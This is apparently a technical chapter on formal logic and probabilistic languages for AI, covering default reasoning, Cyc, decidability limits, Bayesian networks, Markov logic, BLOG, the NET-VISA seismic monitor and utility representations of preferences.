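Ordinary logic has trouble with exceptions because of how it defines entailment. A knowledge base Γ entails a conclusion C if C is true in every possible world where all the sentences in Γ are true. Adding a new sentence A can only eliminate worlds, so C is true in every world that remains, and Γ together with A still entails C. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. It suits mathematics, where a new theorem should never overturn an old one.

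Everyday rules are different because they have exceptions that nobody could list in full. McCarthy's example is the rule that turning the ignition key starts the car, which fails if the battery is dead, the tank is empty or there is a potato in the tailpipe. Suppose a knowledge base contains this rule without its exceptions, along with the fact that somebody turned the key. If we add the driver's report that the car did not start, no possible world fits everything in the knowledge base. The knowledge base then entails every sentence, even those unrelated to cars, because a sentence follows from the premises unless it is false in some world that fits them, and no world does.

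*Default reasoning* lets people keep such a rule and add exceptions later. In Reiter's 1980 version, a simple default has the form "if A is established and nothing established contradicts C, conclude C." When somebody turns the key, the program concludes that the car starts. If someone then adds the facts that the battery is dead and that cars with dead batteries don't start, the default no longer applies and the program withdraws its conclusion. The alarm owner who had to rewrite her rule when a burglar cut the wire could instead have kept it and added a sentence about cut wires.

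Another way to define default reasoning is to have the designer specify which possible worlds are more normal than others. A set of sentences then supports a conclusion if the conclusion is true in the most normal worlds that fit the sentences, even if it is false in other worlds that fit them. New information can rule out all of those most normal worlds, and different conclusions may hold in the most normal worlds that remain.

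Defaults looked like a natural solution to the frame problem too, since a program could assume that nothing changes without a reason. In the mid-1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a story in which this assumption isn't enough. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots Fred. The intended conclusion is that Fred dies, but the defaults allow a second outcome, in which the gun becomes unloaded without cause during the wait and Fred survives. The first outcome breaks the default that Fred stays alive, the second breaks the default that the gun stays loaded, and nothing in the logic favors either one. Researchers later fixed this by formalizing causes, so that an uncaused change counts as abnormal. Reiter's successor-state axioms also avoid the problem, because they list the actions that unload a gun, and waiting isn't one of them.

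The Yale shooting problem, named after Hanks and McDermott's university, matters for the safety argument because a few rules with exact semantics, written by experts, permitted an outcome that the experts had not foreseen. But the experts worked out exactly why on paper, before anyone relied on the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the end of the 1980s programs that computed probabilities were clearly preferable to defaults for many kinds of uncertainty.

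### Cyc

Most of this research used stories of a few sentences. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense on the scale that a general-purpose AI would need. His team wrote axioms by hand about time, objects, people and everyday events, in a language that extended first-order logic. They divided the knowledge into "microtheories", each holding in a particular context, so the whole did not have to be consistent.

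Cyc is the largest test of hand-written logic so far. It contained about a million assertions in 1994 and about 24.5 million in 2017, after well over 1,000 person-years of work, according to commonly cited figures that come from the project itself. It found some specialized uses. For example, the Cleveland Clinic used it to turn medical researchers' questions into database queries. But *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls the results "rather unimpressive" given the resources, and quotes an earlier book that ranked Cyc among the most controversial projects in AI's history.

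Lenat asked in 1995 how far people would get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense, and said experience would settle the question. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, think the question is still open. But they acknowledge that researchers have made great progress on many of the tasks Cyc was meant for, including translation and speech understanding, much of it with neural networks. Programs without explicit common sense also did well on the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to and was supposed to require such common sense.

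This is strong evidence that a capable system can be built without a hand-written encyclopedia of common sense. It doesn't show whether such an encyclopedia would make a system easier to verify, but Lenat's question wasn't about verification. Outsiders could have learned more by examining Cyc, but the full knowledge base was proprietary, and the public version, OpenCyc, contained only a small part of it.

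Chaudhri and colleagues propose a successor based on discussions among more than 50 researchers at a 2025 workshop. They want an open collection of modules instead of one giant knowledge base, and engineers could install each module as easily as a Python library. A nonprofit foundation would run the collection, and contributors could use several formal languages. Each piece of knowledge would come with a record of its origin and the context where it applies. Language models would help with the writing, and people would review the results.

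The proposal corrects Cyc's most obvious institutional mistake but leaves the technical difficulties unsolved. Chaudhri and colleagues note that knowledge written in one formalism usually stays locked into it, and that current theories have no good way to distinguish the meaning of "contains" in "the bottle contains wine" from that in "the wine contains alcohol". The consensus that such a resource is "sorely needed" came from a workshop devoted to building one.

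### Where logic succeeded

The best results came from narrower problems, such as checking chip designs. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong, and the company set aside $475 million to deal with it. Chip makers have since used formal proof much more. A circuit that combines two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test. But engineers can write both the circuit and its intended behavior as propositional formulas, and have a program search for a possible world in which the two disagree. If the program proves there is none, the design is correct for every input.

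According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, planning is the most successful application to come out of McCarthy's program. Databases are a less noticed success. The core of SQL, the standard query language, is close to first-order logic with a fixed list of objects. If a traveler asks an airline database whether there is a direct flight from Detroit to Bologna and the search finds none, the answer is no. Ordinary first-order logic would not justify that answer, because a sentence missing from the database could still be true. The database relies on the *closed-world assumption* that its records are complete.

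This assumption is reasonable for a timetable, because the airline decides which flights exist. Chip designers likewise know every gate in their circuit. Planning works best where someone can list the available actions and their effects. A robot in a family home has no such list, so if its knowledge base doesn't mention a hazard, that isn't evidence that the hazard is absent.

### Limits that more effort cannot remove

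Some obstacles to logic-based AI are mathematical. In propositional logic, a program can always find out whether one sentence entails another by checking every possible world. But 300 statements give more possible worlds than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this may take impossibly long, although modern programs often find shortcuts. In first-order logic there can be infinitely many worlds to check, so a program has to look for a proof instead.

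Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that if premises in first-order logic entail a conclusion, the conclusion can be proved from them. A program that works through all possible proofs in order will therefore eventually find a proof. But if the premises don't entail the conclusion, the search may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid, meaning true in every possible world. So no program can always determine whether one sentence entails another, because α entails β exactly when "if α then β" is valid.

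Turing showed that, for any program and input, one can write first-order sentences that describe each step of the computation and entail "the program stops" exactly when it does stop. A method that always decided entailment would therefore also decide whether any given program stops, and Turing had already proved that no method can do this for every program.

In practice, the designer sets a time limit on the search for a proof. Suppose a robot may act only after it has proved that the action is safe. Running out of time doesn't show whether a proof is impossible or just long, so the robot has to refuse. Refusing is acceptable for a robot about to open a bathroom door, but not for an autopilot during a landing. Switching to a neural network doesn't avoid Church and Turing's result, because the network is also a computation. If it always answers whether a statement can be proved, some of its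 answers will be wrong.

Even in decidable languages, designers face a trade-off between how much a language can express and how easy it is to reason in. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman described this in the mid-1980s by comparing two small languages for describing categories. The first could express "a person all of whose children are doctors", and a program could determine whether one description falls under another in time that grew roughly with the square of their length. The second added one construction, which allowed "a person all of whose *adult* children are doctors". With that addition, every known method for solving the same problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

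First-order logic is itself a compromise between what can be expressed and what can be proved. It cannot define "ancestor" in terms of "parent", because the definition would have to cover chains of parents of any length. Second-order logic can define it, because its quantifiers also range over relations, but no proof system for second-order logic is both sound and complete.

Levesque and Brachman concluded that a general-purpose system that must give correct answers on time should use a restricted language. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected in 1991 that restrictions strict enough to guarantee quick answers leave out too much of what real applications need. Designers then have to put the missing knowledge elsewhere, often in ordinary program code, which the knowledge base's semantics doesn't cover.

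## What makes a probabilistic language universal?

In first-order logic, a designer can write that every burglary sets off the alarm, or that some burglary does not, but she has no simple way to write that nine in ten burglaries set it off. Much of what people know about causes has this form, and since the 1960s logicians, statisticians and AI researchers have designed languages that can express it exactly. The most expressive of these are called *universal* probabilistic languages, though the term means less than it seems to. The weaker languages that came first help explain why.

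### Probabilities attached to sentences

The obvious first step is to keep the sentences of logic and attach a number to each. The logician Haim Gaifman worked out the mathematics in 1964, and Nils Nilsson brought the idea into AI in 1986. A designer might write:

P(burglary) = 0.01

P(alarm) = 0.016

A sentence still gets its probability from the possible worlds, so each line is a condition that some assignments of numbers to worlds meet and others don't. Entailment also works as before. The first line entails that P(burglary and alarm) is at most 0.01, because every assignment that meets the line also meets this bound.

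These statements don't determine how likely a burglary is once the alarm has rung. That probability is P(burglary and alarm) divided by 0.016, and the numerator can be anything from 0 to 0.01, so the result can be anything from 0 to 0.625. The designer can narrow the range by adding statements, but specifying the full distribution takes seven independent numbers even in this small example with eight worlds (the eighth number is whatever brings the total to 1). With thirty basic statements, it takes more than a billion. If she writes the conditions carelessly, they may also contradict each other, and then no distribution fits them all.

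Around 1990 Joseph Halpern and Fahiem Bacchus added quantifiers, which let people state that a ringing alarm is more likely in any burgled house than in any house without a burglar. According to Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability*, this made the language more expressive but did not remove the difficulty. Gaifman's first-order method defined a single distribution only if someone supplied a probability for every sentence about particular objects, as well as conditions on infinitely many sentences that begin with "there is".

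Nilsson suggested that the computer fill the gaps by choosing, from all the distributions that fit, the one with the highest entropy, which roughly means the most evenly spread. This gives one answer, but for the two lines above it makes burglaries and alarms independent, because the designer has not yet written down the connection between them. A burglary therefore still has probability 0.01 after the alarm rings.

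### Networks that settle every number

Judea Pearl's *Bayesian networks*, from the 1980s, avoid the problem through their syntax. The designer draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, without loops, and gives each variable a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose a burglary has probability 0.01 and an earthquake 0.02. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.9 if there is only a burglary, 0.3 if there is only an earthquake, and 0.001 if there is neither. The probability of a world is the product of one entry from each table:

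P(b, e, a) = P(b) × P(e) × P(a | b, e),

where the bar means "given". These are the four worlds in which the alarm rings:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.95 | 0.00019 |
| yes | no | 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.9 | 0.00882 |
| no | yes | 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.3 | 0.00594 |
| no | no | 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.001 | 0.00097 |

They add up to 0.01592, of which the two burglary rows contribute 0.00901. The probability of a burglary given the alarm is therefore 0.00901 / 0.01592, or about 0.57. If the owner also learns that there was an earthquake, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability drops to 0.00019 / 0.00613, or about 0.03.

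Any network without loops defines exactly one distribution, whatever numbers the designer puts in, provided that each variable's probabilities add up to 1 for each combination of its causes' values. The numbers can't contradict each other or leave any world's probability undetermined, because they give every world a probability and these probabilities always add up to 1. We can check the total by summing over effects before their causes. For any fixed values of burglary and earthquake, the alarm's two probabilities add up to 1 and drop out of the sum. The same then happens to the earthquake and the burglary, which leaves a total of 1.

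Networks are also compact. This one needs six numbers, which saves only one, but thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three direct causes each need at most 30 × 8 = 240. The saving comes from the missing arrows. The designer drew no arrow between burglary and earthquake, which asserts that they are independent. If burglars take advantage of earthquakes, this is false, but the network still returns a precise answer. Gaifman's and Nilsson's logics let people leave a question open when they didn't know the answer, whereas a Bayesian network requires a number for everything. Readers can't tell from the number whether it came from ten thousand records or from a guess.

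### Markov logic and a dispute about it

A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, so it shares the weakness of propositional logic: a street of a thousand houses needs a thousand copies of the alarm. One way to bring back quantifiers is *Markov logic*, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006. The designer writes first-order formulas and gives each a weight. A world that breaks a formula becomes less probable instead of impossible. Domingos and Lowd (2019), in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, define the probability of a world ω as

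P(ω) = (1/Z) exp(w₁n₁(ω) + w₂n₂(ω) + …),

where wᵢ is the weight of formula i, nᵢ(ω) is the number of cases in which that formula holds in ω, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

"Markov Logic Networks" works through an example with one formula and one object, which could be "if burglary then alarm" for a single house. Burglary and alarm can each be true or false, so there are four possible worlds. If the formula has weight w, each of the three worlds that satisfy it is eʷ times as probable as the one that violates it. The probability of an alarm given a burglary is therefore 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ). A weight of 2.2 makes this 0.9, and as the weight grows, the soft rule approaches a strict one. Formulas can contradict each other, and their weights determine how much each counts.

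But a weight is not a probability, and it can change probabilities the designer may not have meant to set. If this formula is the only one, a weight of 2.2 also implies a 36% chance of a burglary and a 50% chance of an alarm when there is no burglary. She has to add more formulas to lower both probabilities.

Russell raised a more serious objection in his 2015 article. Weights that suit one number of objects don't carry over to another, and adding irrelevant objects can shift a prediction arbitrarily far. For example, suppose every house has the formula "if alarm then earthquake" with weight 2.2, and nobody knows whether any of the alarms are ringing. If there is an earthquake, the formula holds whether or not a given alarm is ringing, but if there isn't, it holds only when the alarm is silent. Each house therefore multiplies the odds of an earthquake by 2eʷ / (1 + eʷ), about 1.8. With no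 houses, the probability of an earthquake is 0.5. With one house it is 0.64, and with ten it is above 0.99.

In a Bayesian network, an unobserved alarm would make no difference, since its two probabilities add up to 1 whether or not there is an earthquake. The preprint of *Unifying Logic and Probability* explains that languages based on Bayesian networks avoid the problem by describing separately which objects exist and what they are like, and by allowing for objects that nobody has observed.

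Domingos and three colleagues called the objection incorrect in a letter to Communications of the ACM, which had published Russell's article. They argued that any first-order Bayesian network can be written in Markov logic, so Markov logic can't suffer from a problem that such networks avoid. Domingos and Lowd later added that a designer can normalize the weights locally, so that each variable's probabilities add up to 1 given its causes, as in a Bayesian network. They also consider Markov logic fairly robust in practice without this step, because the number of relations per object varies much less than the number of objects, and because the contributions of irrelevant objects cancel out in conditional probabilities. In the example, those contributions cancel if we already know whether there was an earthquake, but none of them cancel if we don't.

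The reply shows that a careful designer can avoid the problem, but it helps less with reading what the designer wrote. To find out what a weight of 2.2 implies about earthquakes, a reader needs to know how many houses there are and which other formulas mention them, whereas an entry in a Bayesian table means the same thing however many houses there are.

### Objects that nobody has listed

Russell prefers to keep the Bayesian tables and add quantifiers to them. A line such as

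Burglary(h) ~ Bernoulli(0.01)

gives every house h its own burglary variable, which is true with probability 0.01. This covers any street, but only if somebody supplies a list of houses, and real data seldom comes with a list. A radar operator sees blips and has to work out how many aircraft there are. In 2002 CiteSeer, a database of research papers, reported more than 120 distinct books by Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, who had written far fewer. Its software worked from citations full of misspellings and variations, and had trouble telling when two of them referred to the same book.

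Brian Milch, Russell and colleagues designed the language BLOG, short for Bayesian logic, for such cases. Its *number statements* give a probability distribution for how many objects of a kind there are. In Russell's example, a town lies on one to three geological regions, each with zero to four houses, and every count in the range is equally likely. Each region either has an earthquake or doesn't, and each house has four possible combinations of burglary and alarm. One region allows 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 possibilities, and the whole model allows 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 worlds. Five short statements define the probability of each world. If the designer uses a distribution without an upper limit, there are infinitely many worlds, but the model stays the same length.

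BLOG keeps the main virtue of Bayesian networks, which is that every well-formed model defines exactly one distribution. In a well-formed model, no variable depends on itself through a loop or on an endless chain of causes. No program can check this for every model, but simple tests can confirm it for many. Russell reports that a BLOG-style model of how researchers write papers and how others misquote them made between a third and a half as many errors as CiteSeer on four standard test sets, without labeled training data.

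### Programs that make random choices

A probabilistic program describes a distribution by producing samples from it. This one is the alarm model again, where flip(p) returns "true" with probability p:

```
ring(burglary, earthquake):
    if burglary and earthquake: return flip(0.95)
    if burglary:                return flip(0.9)
    if earthquake:              return flip(0.3)
    return flip(0.001)

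burglary   = flip(0.01)
earthquake = flip(0.02)
observe ring(burglary, earthquake)
return burglary
```

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its random choices. The "observe" line keeps only the runs in which the alarm rings. The crudest way to get an answer is to run the program a million times. The alarm rings in about 15,900 runs, and about 9,000 of those include a burglary, which again gives 0.57.

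Now suppose that a visitor in the dark hears exactly two alarms and does not know how many houses there are:

```
earthquake = flip(0.02)
houses     = random whole number from 0 to 4
alarms     = 0
repeat houses times:
    if ring(flip(0.01), earthquake): alarms = alarms + 1
observe alarms = 2
return earthquake, houses
```

Two alarms are very unlikely without a common cause, so the probability of an earthquake rises from 0.02 to 0.92. The probability that the street has four houses also rises, from 0.20 to 0.49, and there is a 0.84 probability that at least one house has a silent alarm, even though nobody has observed that house. Russell compares this kind of inference to the discovery of Neptune, whose existence astronomers worked out from the motion of Uranus.

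In a program, calling a random function twice for house 3 may return "true" the first time and "false" the second, unless the programmer tells the computer to store the first answer. Someone who reads such a program as if it were logic will misunderstand it. BLOG avoids this problem because "Burglary(house 3)" has one value in each world. Domingos and Lowd have a different reservation about programs, which is that they have to describe how the data came about. People may want to predict behavior in a social network without modeling how everyone in it became friends.

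### What universality means

A probabilistic language is universal if it can express every computable distribution. A distribution is computable if an ordinary program with access to fair coin tosses can draw samples from it to any desired accuracy. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) states that the most expressive probabilistic languages all describe the same class of distributions, the computable ones.

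*A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2015) notes that, under mild assumptions, adding an operation for random sampling to an ordinary programming language is enough to make it universal. The operation can be as simple as tossing a fair coin. For example, to return "true" with probability 0.01, a program can toss the coin to produce the binary digits of a random number, one at a time, and compare them with the binary digits of 0.01. It stops at the first digit where the two differ and returns "true" if the random number is smaller. This takes two tosses on average and works for any probability whose digits a program can compute. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) defines universality in much the same way, but treats a fully formal theorem for such languages as an open question.

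A Bayesian network with finite tables is not universal because it can't describe quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of tosses until a coin first lands heads. Even a universal language can't describe every distribution. Its programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but a single coin has too many possible probabilities of heads to number this way.

If formal languages make AI safer, it can't be because they are universal, since universality doesn't guarantee that programs are readable. A trained language model defines a computable distribution over texts, so someone could copy it into a universal language as a program with a few lines per layer and billions of constants. The copy would have exact semantics but be as hard to understand as the original.

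Russell makes a stronger claim for expressive languages, that they make knowledge *short*, as when the rules of chess shrink to a page. The claim is well founded when the alternative is a propositional language. The program for the unknown street has about ten lines whether the limit is four houses or four thousand, while the equivalent Bayesian network grows with every house. The difference between two universal languages is limited, because a programmer can write an interpreter for one in the other, and then no program needs to grow by more than the interpreter's length. No language can shorten knowledge that has no pattern. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than one in a thousand tables of a given size can shrink by more than ten bits. Whether Russell is right about an AI's knowledge in general therefore depends on how much pattern the subject has.

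"Universal" often refers to a third idea as well. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data with a mixture of all possible programs, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. This "universal prior" is a single distribution, intended for a learner with no other knowledge, while a universal language is a notation in which a designer can write whichever computable distribution she believes. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the Solomonoff mixture isn't computable. Programs can approximate its values from below, but no program can compute how close the approximations are, so nobody can write the mixture in a universal language.

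### Correct answers that computers cannot reach

The semantics of a probabilistic language determines the right answer to a question, but a computer may be unable to find it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is intractable in the worst case. Any formula of propositional logic can be turned into a Bayesian network by making each of its basic statements a fair coin toss and adding variables that compute whether the formula is true. The formula then has probability above zero exactly when some world makes it true, and no known method can quickly determine this for every formula.

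Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate answers are just as hard to guarantee. Suppose a program could estimate any conditional probability with an error of less than 0.5, which is barely better than no answer. It could first estimate the probability that the first statement is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so "true" is a safe choice. If the estimate is lower, "false" is safe. By repeating this for each remaining statement, with the earlier choices fixed, the program would find a world that makes the formula true, if there is one, and so solve the original hard problem.

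These are worst cases, and exact inference is fast when a network is shaped like a tree. For other networks, most systems take a random walk through the possible worlds. The computer starts in a world that fits the evidence, proposes a small change, such as adding a house, and accepts or rejects it with odds that depend on how probable the two worlds are. Under fairly general conditions, the walk eventually spends time in each world in proportion to its probability, but nobody can say in general how long this takes. Russell judged in 2015 that general-purpose inference was still too slow, and that most real applications needed an expert to design the proposed changes by hand.

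Domingos and his colleagues also disputed this in their letter, writing that researchers had developed many efficient algorithms. Russell replied that this would be excellent news for computer science, since the general problem includes the halting problem, which Turing had proved unsolvable. Domingos sounded more cautious four years later, when he and Lowd called inference "even more challenging" in Markov logic than in the ordinary networks it builds on.

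Ackerman, Freer and Roy showed that no inference method can work for every model in a universal language. Conditioning on a yes-or-no observation means dividing one probability by another. If the observation is an exact real number, such as a temperature with all its decimals, its probability is zero and the division is undefined. Mathematicians usually take ever narrower ranges around the number and find the value that the ratio approaches. They constructed a pair of quantities that a program can easily sample, but whose conditional distribution encodes the answer to the halting problem, so no program can compute that distribution, however long it runs.

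They also proved that conditioning is computable for most everyday models. It is computable if the observations come from a discrete list, if the model supplies suitable densities, or if the measurement includes independent random noise with a smooth enough distribution. The theorem rules out a universal inference program, but it is little obstacle to modeling something like the temperature of bathwater, because every real thermometer has noise.

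Alfred Tarski, whose method of defining meanings underlies all these languages, proved a different kind of limit in the 1930s. A language that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot contain a formula True(x) that holds for all of its own true sentences and no others. Each sentence can be assigned a number, so a formula about numbers can also be about sentences. If the language contained True(x), one could construct a sentence S that is true exactly when True(x) does not hold for S. S would then be true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. A richer language can define truth for the first language, but it cannot define truth for itself.

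This doesn't stop people from giving an AI's knowledge base an exact semantics, because they work from outside, in a richer language. But the AI itself can define truth only for restricted classes of its own sentences, not for all of them at once. The same limit affects priors. If a designer spreads her probability over every hypothesis that one such language can describe, she gives probability zero to a box that correctly answers every question about truth in that language, because no expression in the language describes the box. This does little harm in practice, because an observer only ever sees finitely many answers, and some hypothesis the language can describe will fit them.

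### Listening for nuclear tests

NET-VISA is the best-known example of such a model in daily use on an important problem. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) operates a worldwide network of sensors, and its data center in Vienna uses their signals to work out which earthquakes and explosions took place. Software at each station reports "detections", moments when the signal rose above the background, and about 90% of these are false alarms. Since the early 2000s, the program Global Association (GA) has grouped the detections into events using a grid search and many hand-tuned rules.

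Russell, Nimar Arora and Erik Sudderth replaced the rules with an open-universe model. Its number statement gives a distribution for how many events occur in a period. Each event has a time, a location, a depth and a magnitude. Events are more probable where earthquakes have been common, but they can occur anywhere on Earth, since a country could test a bomb anywhere. The probability that a station detects each type of seismic wave from an event depends on the event's distance, depth and magnitude. Each station also produces false detections at its own rate. Inference searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections. If a station should have detected an event but didn't, that is evidence that the event didn't happen.

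Russell's article reports that the official automatic bulletin missed 27.4% of the 27,294 known events with magnitudes between 3 and 4 in 2009, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%, about 60% fewer. Comparisons with dense regional networks suggested that NET-VISA also found up to 50% more real events than the center's expert analysts. Its location estimate for North Korea's February 2013 test was 0.75 km from the tunnel entrance.

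These figures come from the people who built the system, but later results at the data center are consistent with them. In a trial on data from 2013, the center compared the bulletins with a set of events that seismologists had located independently. NET-VISA found 93 of these events that both GA and the analysts had missed. In routine operation between July 2018 and July 2019, its list contained 86% of the events in the analysts' final bulletin, compared with 70% for GA's. That comparison is less independent, because the analysts had built the bulletin partly from the two lists.

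Reviewers worried that a model trained on past earthquakes would overlook a bomb in a quiet region. The engineers could answer by looking up the term for location, which showed that the 2013 test's unusual site took 12.7 points off its score, leaving 821.5. Explicit models are meant to make this kind of check possible. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) points out that seismologists can also improve the system by refining the model, without changing the inference. The paper presents a successor to the system, SIGVISA, which extends the model to the raw waveforms. On data from the western United States, SIGVISA found three times as many events as earlier methods and cut the average location error to a quarter.

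NET-VISA benefited from a century of seismological research, which went into its model, and from a special search procedure that its developers wrote instead of relying on general inference. Even so, adoption has been slow. In 2015 Russell wrote that the CTBTO intended to deploy NET-VISA as soon as possible. Analysts have used it since January 2018 to find events that GA missed, but a CTBTO conference talk was still titled *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023). One obstacle is that GA's output fits rules that people wrote with GA in mind. A review by CTBTO (2023) found that NET-VISA performed better, but that some of its events did not meet the center's official criteria, and that enforcing those criteria would lower its performance by 5%. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues,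 September 2025) reports that the center adds NET-VISA's events to its standard lists, which suggests that NET-VISA still supplements GA.

The engineers also had to decide how much recent data NET-VISA should use in its weekly training. They tried several periods and chose sixty days, which gave the best results when they counted a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one. The model supplies probabilities for both kinds of error, but the factor of ten was a human judgment about how much each kind matters.

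## Can one language express every ordering of what is desirable?

The engineers who trained NET-VISA had to decide how much worse a missed event is than a false one, and a single number was enough. An AI system that acts in the world has to compare many more outcomes. A *desirability ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. The claim of universality for probabilities has a counterpart for these orderings, which is that one formal language can express all of them. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, defends a version of this claim, arguing that utility functions can express any complete and transitive preferences, including those that people normally state as rules. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they tie. They are *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is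 at least as good as C.

Hibbard's version is true when there are finitely many possible worlds, but can fail when there are infinitely many. Also, some sensible preferences are not complete.

### A number for every world

For finitely many worlds, the proof numbers each world by counting the worlds it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as every world that B is at least as good as, so A's number is no lower than B's. If A is strictly better, its number is higher, because A's count includes A and B's does not. Completeness ensures that the ordering already compares every pair of worlds, so the numbers add no new comparisons.

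Suppose a pharmacy's delivery system can succeed or fail at getting a patient's medicine to her (m) and at keeping her prescription private (p), which makes four possible worlds. The pharmacist ranks both as best, then medicine only, then privacy only, then neither. The proof assigns these worlds the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, but 10, 4, 3 and 0 would represent the ranking just as well, because only the order matters so far.

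### Weights on formulas

A utility function can be written as a table with a number for every world, but the table soon gets too long to write out. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) studies a language that replaces the table with a list of logical formulas, each with a weight. The utility of a world is the sum of the weights of the formulas that are true in it. Markov logic uses the same kind of sum to set probabilities.

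This language can express every utility function over finitely many worlds. The designer can write one formula for each world that is true only there, such as "m and not p", and give it that world's utility as its weight. But that is just the table in another notation. A neater method uses only facts joined by "and", without "not", and starts with the smallest formulas. With utilities of 0 for neither, 4 for medicine only, 3 for privacy only and 10 for both, m must have weight 4 and p must have weight 3. Together they contribute 7 to the world with both, so "m and p" needs a weight of 3 to make up the difference. In general,

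w(X) = Σ (−1)^(|X| − |Y|) u(Y), over all sets Y contained in X.

Here w(X) is the weight of the formula "all the facts in X are true", |X| is the number of facts in X, and u(Y) is the utility of the world in which exactly the facts in Y are true. For m and p together, the weight is 10 − 4 − 3 + 0 = 3. Every utility function has exactly one list of weights in this format.

The weight on p depends on whether the formulas are built with "and" or "or", so it doesn't show by itself how much privacy matters. Uckelman and colleagues show that both kinds of formula can express the same utilities (apart from a constant, which is zero here). With "or", the same four utilities give m a weight of 7, p a weight of 6 and "m or p" a weight of −3. The weight on p is 3 with "and", which is what privacy adds when the medicine doesn't arrive, and 6 with "or", which is what it adds when the medicine does arrive.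 The semantics determines the utility of every world, but readers need the whole list to know what any single weight means.

What the language can express also depends on which formulas can have weights. If designers can put weights only on single facts, each fact has to add the same amount of utility whatever else is true. The utilities in the example don't fit this restriction, but weights of 2 for m and 1 for p still give the pharmacist's *ranking* of the four worlds. The extra 3 for having both matters only when outcomes are uncertain.

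### Adding uncertainty

Suppose the goals are to deliver medicine and keep the prescription private. One plan is sure to deliver the medicine but expose the prescription, and another has an even chance of achieving both goals or neither. If the utilities are 10 for both goals, 4 for delivery alone, 3 for privacy alone and 0 for neither, the risky plan averages 5, which is higher than the safe plan's 4. If they are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead, the risky plan averages 1.5, which is lower than the safe plan's 2. Both sets of utilities rank the worlds in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which plan is better.

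In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this by ranking *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. They assumed that the ranking obeys four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, either one is better or they tie.
- Transitivity: if K is no better than L, and L is no better than M, then K is no better than M.
- Continuity: if L ranks between K and M, then some mixture of K and M ties with L.
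- Independence: if M is better than L, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third lottery.

They proved that a ranking obeys all four axioms exactly when some utility function gives better lotteries a higher *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

Continuity gives the numbers a meaning. Suppose "neither" is worth 0 and "both" is worth 10. Then "medicine only" is worth 4 if the pharmacist considers it exactly as good as a 40% chance of "both" and a 60% chance of "neither". Independence lets us substitute that gamble for "medicine only" in any larger lottery. Doing the same for the other outcomes reduces every lottery to a single chance of getting "both", and the lottery with the higher chance is better. The only arbitrary choices are the zero point and the size of the unit, as with temperature scales.

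Hibbard applies this to a police robot that sees a hitman aiming at a victim. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction, so it gives no clear answer. Hibbard instead assigns values to nine outcomes, in which each man is dead, wounded or unhurt. With the probabilities he assumes, shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and not shooting has 0.36. In his table of values, an unhurt victim adds 0.8, an unhurt hitman adds 0.2, and a wounded man adds half as much as an unhurt one. Anyone who reads the table can see that the robot counts harm to the victim four times as heavily as harm to the hitman, and can object if they think that is wrong.

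### Ranking propositions

An AI's knowledge base contains sentences, and few of them describe a whole world or a lottery. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a way to rank sentences directly in 1965. The desirability of a proposition A is the average utility of the worlds where it is true, weighted by their probabilities:

des(A) = Σ P(ω) u(ω) / P(A), over all worlds ω in which A is true.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.2 for both, 0.3 for medicine only, 0.3 for privacy only and 0.2 for neither. Then

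des(m) = (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) / 0.5 = 6.4

des(p) = (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 3) / 0.5 = 5.8.

In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) suggest that one event is more desirable to a person than another if news of it would please them more. Their example is Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal and hopes that the editor handling it will be Alice rather than Bob. She doesn't care about the editors themselves, but thinks Alice is more likely to accept the paper.

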